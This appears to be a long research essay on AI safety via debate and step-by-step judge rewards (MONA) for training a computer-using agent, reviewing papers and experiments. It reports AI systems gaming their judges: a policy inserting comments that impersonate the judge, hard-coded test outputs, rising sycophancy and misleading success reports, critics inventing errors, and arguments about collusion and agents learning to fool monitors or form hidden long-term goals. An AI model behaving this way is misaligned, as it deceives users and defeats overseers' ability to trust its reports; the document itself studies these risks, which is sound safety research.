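"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has heard only one line of argument, with nothing about beaches or prices. But if both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best reply at every turn, so this one line is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

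Complexity theory makes the idea precise. Let H be a fast judge, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Let x be an argument and y a reply to it. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge hears | Condition for winning | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P |
| One argument | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
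| An argument and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| A long exchange | ∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check. PSPACE is the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

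A debate about the number of primes below a billion shows how such a judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. One debater states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

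The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who is always right about the last question. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to achieve its result. One known difficulty is the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater may produce a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater can't locate, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false.

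*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two later protocols by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), the honest debater needs only moderate computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. Prover-estimator debate (2025) is meant to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate. Elasky and colleagues treat both as formal results and separate them from the debates they and others have run with language models.

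### Whether a click is a claim that anyone can check

All of this theory requires the debate to end in something the judge can verify. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to reveal small parts of a source too large for the judge to read, such as one passage from a web page, but only if the debaters can't falsify what they reveal. They write that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

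Under the proposal, the supervisor may not check what happened after an action such as a click, so a debate about whether the action will turn out well cannot be settled by the outcome. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) draws a similar distinction between solving a system of equations, where it is easy to tell who won and the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, and harder questions, such as which restaurant to visit for dinner.

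Many objections to a click don't depend on predicting what happens next, though. The opponent won the debate about the deposit mostly by quoting the page and the instruction. It could do the same for a wrong date, a missing permission or a return to a page that had already proved useless. Debate should work well for errors like these, but less well for choosing between two unfamiliar links, where both debaters are guessing about pages they haven't seen.

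Debaters could also, in principle, narrow a disagreement about a forecast to a single step. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a simulation in which one debater states the result after n steps and after n/2 steps, and the opponent picks the half that contains the mistake. For a thirty-click booking, about five rounds would narrow the disagreement to the effect of one click. The judge could settle that if it had learned how the website works, or if the trainers showed it the next screen, as Shah recommended. But this protocol works only for deterministic simulations, and a real booking site isn't deterministic, because another customer may take the last table.

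A more modest approach is to have the judge report its confidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges gave probabilities, so they could express low confidence when a debate gave them no useful information. Debate can still be useful when it leaves some questions unresolved, as long as the judges are not confidently wrong in ways a debater can exploit. If a judge gives 0.5 to all eight candidate clicks, the agent learns nothing from that screen, which is much better than learning something false.

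### When debate helps a judge

The first experiments mostly measured whether a judge reached better verdicts after a debate. In early tests with short debates about long stories, human judges did no better than they did without debate. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found an improvement when the judge couldn't see the story and the debaters could quote from it. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so some of it came from the debaters finding evidence rather than from better checking. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller benefits.

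A judge of clicks can see the screen, which is closer to the less favourable case for debate. Over a long task, however, the relevant screenshot may be one of several hundred, and Wan and colleagues found that judges do worse as the number of screenshots grows. A debater that points to the right screenshot then helps the judge in much the same way as one that quotes from a story the judge cannot see.

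Elasky and colleagues studied when debate improves a reward. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline, called consultancy, had a supporter but no critic. They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. They also measured how often the judge had done some checking of its own when its verdict was correct.

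| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
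| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the third improvement fell to 7.3 points.)

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The two judges that gained nothing had critics no better than themselves, and they tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Before adding debates, a developer could measure whether the critic recognises bad clicks more reliably than the judge does alone.

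For the three judges that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a bad click reinforces it. The critic's first statement produced all the improvement. Judges gave the same verdict with and without further replies in 94 to 99 percent of cases, so the first exchange might have been enough in the deposit example.

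### Training with debate

A judge that does better on a fixed set of debates may still fail once the debaters and the agent have trained against it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave an encouraging early result: training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. But the debaters only argued for assigned answers to multiple-choice questions, so the experiment didn't train any model to give better answers.

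Kenton and colleagues trained a policy, a model roughly comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to give better answers to competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge had no answer key and was not updated during training. In the debate version, the same policy also wrote critiques, with a maximum length that ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs.

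Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while its reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers raised accuracy to 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

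The stability is more important than the improvement of two percentage points, which is small. Without true answers to compare with, a developer can't see when accuracy begins to fall and so doesn't know when to stop. The same problem arises with a judge of clicks whenever the task has no result that a program can check.

The critics behaved less well than these figures suggest. Some objections identified steps the solution had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues had told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because its reward was 1 − r. Without the word limit, the critic wrote longer arguments, which the judge favoured, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking of the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

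In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend some of this. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, because the developer keeps only the policy's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. A critic that lowers the scores of all eight candidate clicks by the same amount does little harm, because their advantages don't change. It does harm if its false objections succeed more often against some good clicks than against bad ones. For example, the critic might find that the judge always lowers a click's score when an objection contains the word "payment", and the agent would then learn to avoid payments that the user had authorised.

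In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this, and selecting the strongest critiques brought almost no further improvement. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

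The results probably differ because of how long the policy had to adapt. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a full training run, in which the policy can learn what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a trained critic may become useful only after the solutions have begun to exploit an untrained one. Training on billions of clicks would give the agent plenty of time to find such exploits, so the opponent should probably keep learning.

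Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler alternative in which the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it did a judge that saw only one solution. Biddulph's raters also compare two steps, so any protection in that scheme must come from the debaters and the people rather than the comparison.

Shah, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had reasoned that a weak agent needs no debate because it would be unlikely to hack its judge. The policy in the experiment started training slightly worse than its judge at the problems and still learned to fool it, although by then it had become better than the judge at mathematics. But a written solution, unlike a click, has room for comments that impersonate a judge. PRO-CUA's agents improved with a single judge and no debate, and Shah is probably right about agents that only click and type short entries.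 The argument is weaker when the judge also reads the agent's thoughts, since these give the agent as much room to persuade as the mathematics solutions did.

### Debates about actions

No published experiment appears to have trained a computer-using agent with debates about its actions. The closest training experiment outside mathematics may be *Debate as Reward* (2026), by Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, which trained a model to propose research ideas. Two analysts discussed whether an idea matched the one in a published paper, and an evaluator turned the discussion into a reward of 0 or 1. On 177 examples labelled by experts, 85 percent of the ideas that a single judge approved were real matches, compared with 100 percent for the full panel. But the panel could read the published abstract, whereas a judge of a computer-using agent's actions has no such reference. Giving it one would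 amount to using the matching rule that PRO-CUA's judge outperformed.

Other researchers have used debate to choose actions without training on the verdicts. In *DSCD-Nav* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot searched unfamiliar homes for an object. Before each move, one model recommended the direction most likely to lead to the object. A second model judged the move on safety and on what the robot would be able to see, and either agreed or proposed a specific alternative. The two models debated for up to three rounds, and an arbiter chose the move.

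When the two models debated, the robot found the object in 73.0 percent of attempts, compared with 62.4 percent using only the first model and 56.5 percent using only the second. Success rose with the number of rounds, from 51.3 percent with one to 65.6 percent with two and 73.5 percent with four. A single round was worse than letting the first model decide alone. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that replies did not help with code and puzzles. The difference may be because the debate in An and colleagues' work was meant to reach agreement on a move, not to produce a winner, so later rounds allowed the models to revise their choices.

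This is the best available evidence that two models with different concerns can improve the choice of a single action that neither can check in advance. It provides little evidence about debaters trained to win, and the robot could usually recover from a bad move by turning round.

*No Action Without a NOD* (2026), by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, is about bookings. They used six different models to test agents that serve customers of a simulated shop and airline. One of their comparison methods is called "multi-agent debate", but its three agents propose actions independently and then vote. This method beat a plain agent in only five of twelve comparisons.

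In Yang and colleagues' own system, by contrast, one model keeps a written record of what the customer wants and what remains to be done, and another chooses the actions. A separate reviewer examines only the actions that change something outside the conversation, such as placing an order, and can approve them, send them back or block them. Across four Qwen models, the share of airline tasks that failed mainly because the agent broke the company's rules fell from 31.7 to 10.5 percent. The written record accounted for part of the improvement in completed tasks, but the reviewer was positioned to prevent this kind of failure because it checked actions before they took effect.

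A developer could use debate in the same selective way, for the $40 deposit but not for a click on "Menu". This would avoid most of the computation needed to debate every basic action.

### Copies of the agent in every role

Kokotajlo suggested that the judges could be copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they would improve as the agent did. Biddulph also thought it sensible to use copies as the debaters and the judge, unless they might collude. A fixed judge, by contrast, falls further behind the agent with every round of training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that an agent trained strongly enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws.

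Copies of one model seem to work as debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that one model could learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, although they warn that learning one role might interfere with the other. Their judge was a separate, weaker model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge is a copy too. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped their judges only when the critic was better at recognising errors. A critic has no such advantage over an identical judge, so debate may not help in that case. Giving the judge extra thinking time would put the critic at a disadvantage.

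The customer-service experiment supports the same conclusion. Without a reviewer, Yang and colleagues' system completed an average of 50.0 percent of shop tasks and 39.3 percent of airline tasks across the four Qwen models. The averages were 48.8 and 39.8 percent when the reviewer was the same model as the agent, and 53.4 and 43.7 percent when it was GPT-5.1. A reviewer apparently misses many of the mistakes that the same model missed as the agent. Similarly, when An and colleagues gave both debaters the same concerns, the two disagreed on only 5 percent of moves after three rounds, compared with 15.6 percent for debaters with different concerns.

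Training a model to use a computer better also doesn't automatically make it a better judge. If the judge learns only by sharing the agent's updates, and those updates come from the judge's own scores, a mistaken preference can reinforce itself with nothing to correct it. Biddulph's human ratings would correct such mistakes, which is a strong argument for keeping people involved even if the judge is a copy of the agent.

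Collusion would be a more deliberate failure, in which the opponent doesn't point out a bad click, so that the other copy of the model can earn the reward. The scoring rule discourages this, since an opponent that ignores a flaw gives up reward it could have won. The debaters also can't gain by taking turns letting each other win. Irving and colleagues point out that when one side's gain is the other's loss, remembering past debates doesn't change the best way to play.

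But training can only reinforce attacks that the opponent sometimes makes. If the opponent never criticises a certain kind of click, it never receives the higher reward for doing so, and it can continue to say nothing about those clicks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool a judge. They rely on starting with models that don't collude, and on rewards that give those models no incentive to start.

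Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of collusion by instructing the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge about them. With training, the policy's accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, but the critic kept inventing errors. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debaters told to underperform on one topic agreed with each other less on that topic than on others, the opposite of what collusion would produce. Both results come from models that were following a prompt, and a model with its own reasons to protect its copies might be harder to correct. A developer who expects to need debate later therefore has some reason to start using it while the agent is still too weak to need it.

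## Actions that satisfy the judge without being good

Kokotajlo's first objection was that training would teach the agent to exploit the judges with actions that look good but accomplish nothing. This can happen only if the judge repeatedly scores a useless action above the useful ones available on the same screen, and the agent tries that action often enough for training to reinforce it.

A judge can approve many bad actions without meeting the first condition. The best version of SeekJudge would approve about 57 percent of errors but 96 percent of good actions, so a typical error would score lower than a typical good action. But training favours whichever actions score best, and the judge may approve some kinds of error every time. Those errors would score 0.04 higher than a good action on average. Suppose the agent opens the restaurant's cancellation policy before booking and says this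 is to protect the user from fees. If the judge always approves this step but occasionally rejects a click on "Book a table", the agent will gradually learn to read the policy first.

Shah's reply about weak agents implies that the damage here is limited. The judge sees the history and has no reason to approve reading the policy a second time, so the agent wastes only a click or two. Under MONA, each click also earns only its own score, so the agent gains nothing from prolonging the task. If later approvals counted towards earlier actions, it could earn more by adding plausible checks and collecting a point for each. The agent could still go from the cancellation policy to the dress code and then to the parking instructions, because the reward favours finishing only if the judge does.

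### When the agent outgrows the judge

A weak agent finds few actions that satisfy the judge without being good, because it can't predict the judge well. A stronger agent can, and the judge may also be unable to follow what the agent does. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the policy was already better at mathematics than the judge by the time it learned to fool it.

In a 2020 discussion of one-step training, Shah assumed that the overseer would be more powerful than the agent, for example because debaters help it or because it works slowly while the agent has to be fast. He wrote that developers who want an agent more powerful than its overseer are relying on the agent to generalise correctly from what the overseer can judge. He did not expect one-step training to be much better than ordinary RL at achieving that, if it was better at all.

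According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a capable agent finds so much to exploit because a judge reduces everything the designers care about to one number. Very different behaviours can then receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. The paper distinguishes four things an agent can exploit: surface features such as length and politeness, reasoning that the model makes up to fit an answer, weaknesses of the judge itself, and the tools, tests or logs through which the judge observes the work. MONA helps mainly with the last, because tampering with a log usually takes preparation that is rewarded later. An agent can exploit any of the other three in a single step.

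### Hacks that need only one step

The coding agent in the MONA experiments sometimes wrote a long chain of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long programs outweighed the reward for doing this, but a shorter trick would have avoided the penalty.

Kokotajlo's judge would read the program instead of counting the tests it passed, and a chain of special cases is easy to spot. Farquhar and colleagues similarly claim that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. They call this argument pragmatic, and it depends on designers keeping steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

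Smaller steps don't help with every single-step hack, though. Farquhar and colleagues' other example is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they already believe because people rate such answers highly. Each reply is already a natural step, and the rater still rewards it. A computer-using agent can do the same whenever it reports to the user. The message "Your table is booked and everything went smoothly" is pleasing even if the agent accepted a deposit that the user would have refused.

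One remedy for sycophancy, proposed by Liang and colleagues in 2025, is to show raters a simulated outcome of the model's advice before they score it. A rater who sees the user lose a deposit is less likely to reward the cheerful message. But this conflicts with MONA, because the score then depends on consequences, which gives the agent a reason to arrange consequences that look good. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the proposal but prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and use other methods against single-step hacks, at least for future superhuman models. The simulated outcome might well be the better choice for a restaurant booking, where there are few ways to stage a false outcome.

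### What the agent's explanation adds

Many clicks are hard to judge without knowing their purpose. If the agent opens the user's calendar while making a booking, the judge may consider this a distraction until the agent explains that it is checking whether Friday is free. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make single-step hacking more likely.

Training has far more room to find an explanation that sways the judge than a click that does. A screen may have fifty things to click, most of them obviously wrong, while a ten-word explanation built from a thousand common words could take 10<sup>30</sup> forms. The update also reinforces both the explanation and the click, whichever of them earned the approval. When Sun and colleagues tested judges for whole attempts, removing the text changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, which suggests that the text matters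 a great deal.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes how an agent could gradually learn to mislead its judge. The agent first learns to explain clearly why it proposes a step, which is useful. Its explanations then become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false where the judge can't check them. There is no obvious point at which the judge should stop trusting them.

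The judge can limit this by giving weight only to statements it can verify, such as "the form still shows two guests", which it can compare with the screenshot. It can't verify "I am unsure whether the user eats fish", because that depends on the agent's internal state, and an agent trained on approval will say it whenever that helps.

Letting the judge read the agent's thoughts as well doesn't solve the problem, because training then shapes them in the same way as the explanation. A developer could keep the thoughts out of the reward and have people inspect a sample for signs that the agent is reasoning about its judge. But readable text can still omit the reason for a decision, as the hidden nationality in the loan experiment shows.

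### What happened when models trained against a learned judge

Training that scores one reply at a time is close to MONA in this respect, because each reply is a single step with its own reward. Experiments on chatbots and short programs therefore give some evidence about single-step hacking, although they don't test computer use.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judge was a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. It scored whole answers and did not change while the language model trained. In one experiment, the team measured how often the model gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer. In another, they used GPT-4 to identify programs that gamed the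 visible tests, for example by hard-coding the outputs. They also ran the programs on tests the model had not seen.

The table gives percentages for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, apart from helpfulness, which is a score.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Programs that game the tests | Programs that pass unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| One reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
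| One reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Reward model with an auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Training against one reward model almost doubled sycophancy and raised the share of programs that gamed the tests from about one in 26 to more than half. The other two language models changed by similar amounts. But helpfulness and the share of programs that passed the unseen tests also rose, so the models got better at the task while learning to exploit the judge. These results suggest that an agent trained this way would book more tables than before but also mislead the user more often. They don't support Kokotajlo's prediction that the agent would accomplish nothing.

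The result was worse in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. In both experiments the model wrote text, whereas PRO-CUA's agents mostly clicked and typed short entries. The PRO-CUA team did not look for reward hacking, so it is still unclear how reliable a judge of clicks would remain in a longer run.

### Repairing the judge

The simplest remedy is to use several judges. If three judges each approved 57 percent of errors and made their mistakes independently, all three would approve only 0.57<sup>3</sup>, or about 19 percent, of errors. If they made the same mistakes, all three would still approve 57 percent. Beigi and colleagues' results fall between these two cases. Averaging several reward models removed about half of the rise in sycophancy but less than a third of the rise in gamed programs, and it lowered helpfulness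 by 12 points. Reward models trained on the same data share its biases, so they often agree on a bad answer. Judges built on different base models, or given different information, might share fewer mistakes.

The penalty for drifting from the original model reduced sycophancy but also reduced helpfulness. Farquhar and colleagues object to such penalties on principle, because how far a model has drifted is a poor measure of how dangerous its behaviour is. The right strength for the penalty is also hard to choose when nobody can see the hacking.

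Retraining the judge did better. Beigi and colleagues trained a separate model, the Hacker, to find answers that the reward model overrated, then retrained the reward model on those answers. This removed about 73 percent of the rise in sycophancy and 46 percent of the rise in gamed programs. But they did this once, before the main run, so the result doesn't show whether repeated retraining would keep up with an agent that is still learning.

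Their auditor came closer to a contest between two learners. It is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. It trained against the Hacker, which earned reward for high scores and for escaping detection. In the main run, the language model then received

R × A<sup>γ</sup>

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severely suspicion reduces it. With γ equal to 1, an answer with a score of 0.9 and a 20 percent chance of being genuine earns only 0.18. The auditor removed 93 percent of the rise in sycophancy and 73 percent of the rise in gamed programs with almost no loss of helpfulness.

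If the auditor learned too quickly, the Hacker got no useful signal, but if the auditor learned too slowly, it missed new exploits. The team therefore updated the auditor only when the Hacker was getting past it, and kept earlier exploits in the training data so that the auditor would still catch them. They froze the auditor for the main run. The method needs access to the judge's activations, which a developer who rents a commercial model as judge doesn't have.

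Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. A mistake that neither model can detect never enters the retraining data. New human verdicts can correct such mistakes, but only where people recognise them. Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that an agent able to fool a human observer can also fool a classifier trained on that observer's labels. The classifier is probably easier to fool, because classifiers often give strange outputs on inputs unlike their training data.

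In the comments on that post, Shah replied that an overseer only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit it systematically, which is a high bar but much lower than perfection. Shah also objected to treating the hostile agent as flawless and every model that helps the overseer as flawed. Byrnes conceded that assistants about as capable as the agent might keep it from going very far, but still expected the agent to learn from whatever they missed.

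A developer also needs to know whether the repairs are working, and can find out through human checks that are kept out of the reward. If one approved step in a hundred exploits the judge, a person who examines 300 random approved steps has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that does, since 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95. The person still has to recognise it, and steps that look good to a model may look good to a person too. The checker should therefore have more information than the judge, such as what happened after the step. Using this information doesn't violate MONA as long as the findings never become rewards.

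That rule will be difficult to keep. When people find an exploit, they naturally want to penalise it, and the agent may then learn a version that the checkers don't notice. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria. A developer who corrects the judge therefore needs a second set of checks that weren't used to correct it.

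### Goals beyond the step

An agent that games its judge may still care only about the current score, but a deeper objection is that one-step rewards could produce an agent with longer-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA can't rule this out, because the kind of agent that does well in training might also act on its own plans. They trace the concern largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's 2020 arguments against myopic training.

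Ngo's first argument is that training on one step at a time doesn't make an agent think one step at a time. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s. Ordinary RL would learn exactly the same values from the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max<sub>a′</sub> M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is an action available there. Suppose γ is 0.9, the judge gives "Book a table" 0.9, and the best action on the next page gets 1. The equivalent reward for the click is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Ordinary RL then adds the discounted value of the next page and arrives at 0.9 again. An agent that plans ahead to work out which click leads to a table would do well under either kind of training, so approval doesn't select against planning. Shah agreed with this, and said that he did not regard short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of the method.

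Ngo also doubted that one-step training would prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to work propaganda into it. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, is influenced by the propaganda in its own prediction, and approves the paragraph. A supervisor that can't predict in such detail avoids this influence, but it also can't reward good plans that depend on details. Ngo concluded that any supervisor able to train a competitive agent would be evaluating long-term consequences anyway, with the same weaknesses.

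Shah replied that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in an outcome reward. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that learned to drive in circles because circling earned points. A person asked to approve each action would not have approved of this. Ngo thought this worked only for tasks where people already know what good behaviour looks like. For a new strategy, the supervisor would have to predict the outcome and decide how good it was, which amounts to calculating an outcome reward in advance.

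Shah's argument seems stronger for most computer work. A judge can reject an unauthorised payment by applying a rule, without predicting the rest of the booking. Ngo's argument applies better to an agent that runs a company, where the judge can't evaluate a step without a detailed forecast.

Training can reinforce small acts of tampering before an agent has any general intention to tamper. The agent in the camera game learned from reward alone to block the camera, and current coding agents often exploit the tests that check their work. These examples weaken another of Ngo's arguments, which was that agents would hardly ever tamper with their own training by accident, so an agent that did so would already have wanted to, and one-step rewards would come too late. MONA addresses tampering that takes several steps.

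### Why an agent might care about the future

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes gives a more specific account of how long-term aims could arise. Predicting the future helps an agent predict what an auditor will approve, because the auditor's expectations are partly correct. The agent's expectations about the future will therefore correlate with its reward. An agent whose goal is a table on Friday will make much the same clicks as one whose goal is approval for each click, and training reinforces both goals. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model learns an aim that fits its training but differs from the intended one.

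Whenever the agent gives up immediate approval to pursue a later goal, training will discourage it from doing so again. Byrnes accepts this, but points out that approval and the later goal may never conflict until the agent meets a situation very unlike its training. A sufficiently capable agent could then take a first, irreversible step towards its own goal, and the low score would come too late to prevent it.

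Byrnes's concern applies only if the agent thinks enough within each step to plan and to model the auditors. An agent does far less of this when it chooses one click after a short thought than when it brainstorms for an hour. Byrnes is also writing about future systems that learn mainly through a powerful form of RL, as the human brain arguably does, and says the conclusions may not carry over to language models.

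The July 2025 post argues more broadly that all "behaviorist" reward functions will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as almost every reward function in the research literature does. Because no supervisor catches every violation, the agent actually receives "negative reward for getting caught lying and stealing", and it learns to avoid getting caught. In Byrnes's view, more traps don't change this, just as a prisoner punished for several failed escapes would still leave if a riot left the gate open.

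A judge that scores clicks and written explanations fits this definition, so the argument seems to apply to Kokotajlo's scheme. But Byrnes treats MONA separately and rejects it mainly because of what such an agent couldn't do. The worry about long-term desires is a secondary reason. Byrnes moved it to a footnote after Shah objected, and described it only as something that might go wrong.

Shah objected that any reward covers a limited period, and that secretly gathering power should appeal to an agent only if it brings reward within that period. The period is currently short, and MONA would keep it short. Byrnes answered that people's plans are not limited in this way by the rewards they have experienced, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan. This shows that a learner can form long-term aims from short experience, but it is weaker evidence that an agent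 will do so when each reward in its training covers only a single step.

The agent might also learn to care about the score itself. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, calls this a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. *Physics of RL* suggests, using a mathematical toy model, that more varied training makes an agent more likely to reason about what earns reward, since that reasoning is useful in every task while a habit is useful in only a few. Training on general computer use would be extremely varied. An agent that seeks approval for the current step would mostly behave as its judge wants, but it would look for single-step hacks deliberately instead of stumbling on them.

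### Whether gaming one step is the lesser danger

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent that games single steps is much less dangerous than one that games long plans, partly because designers can keep each step small. Another reason is that rewards for distant outcomes encourage goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining money, influence or access to more computers, while a judge's approval encourages these goals only if the judge approves of them. They expect single-step hacking to produce useless behaviour more often.

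Karnofsky similarly argued to Byrnes that proposing steps which look better than they are is a bad habit, but not one that leads an AI system to escape human control. Byrnes tends to agree, and accepts that the method solves the problem it was designed for, in which training rewards an agent for small, unnoticed acts of power-seeking until they become large ones. They disagree about misgeneralized goals, which Karnofsky thinks are noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewards for unintended outcomes, but which Byrnes still regards as a massive unsolved problem.

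When Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker only to game programming tests, its sycophancy rose by 22.5 percent, although nothing rewarded it for that. So learning to exploit a judge in one kind of task can affect behaviour in another. The Hacker is an extreme case, because its reward explicitly included evading detection. Sycophancy is also a single-step failure, so the result does not show that a habit of gaming single steps grows into long-term scheming. It is still a reason not to ignore exploits that seem harmless.

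The claim is also weaker for computer actions that can do serious harm in one step. An agent that reads a cancellation policy to get a higher reward from its judge wastes a few seconds, but one that gets the same judge to approve a bank transfer may lose the user's money.

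## What the agent would fail to learn

A judge can also do harm by failing to approve good actions, because the agent then never learns them. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes argues that once AI systems become advanced, the agent would lose a great deal of ability this way, perhaps so much that it could achieve nothing of significance. Researchers call the ability lost by using a safety method its alignment tax. Byrnes measures it by imagining two companies, one that must use the method and one that may build the most powerful AI it can, and asking how much more powerful the second company's AI would be.

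The argument starts from the premise that the agent doesn't care about the project. Byrnes compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge whether the email looked like a good idea. Even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss, but this agent doesn't. The real consequences of an action therefore matter to it only if the judge foresees them.

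### The email to the bolt supplier

Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but to know that, the judge would have to understand the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy. The agent has built up that understanding over the whole project, but the judge hasn't. Because the agent is trained only for approval, the judge also has to pick this email out of a thousand or a million similar proposals as the one that advances the project, not just find it reasonable. Byrnes thinks a judge could do this only by redoing much of the project.

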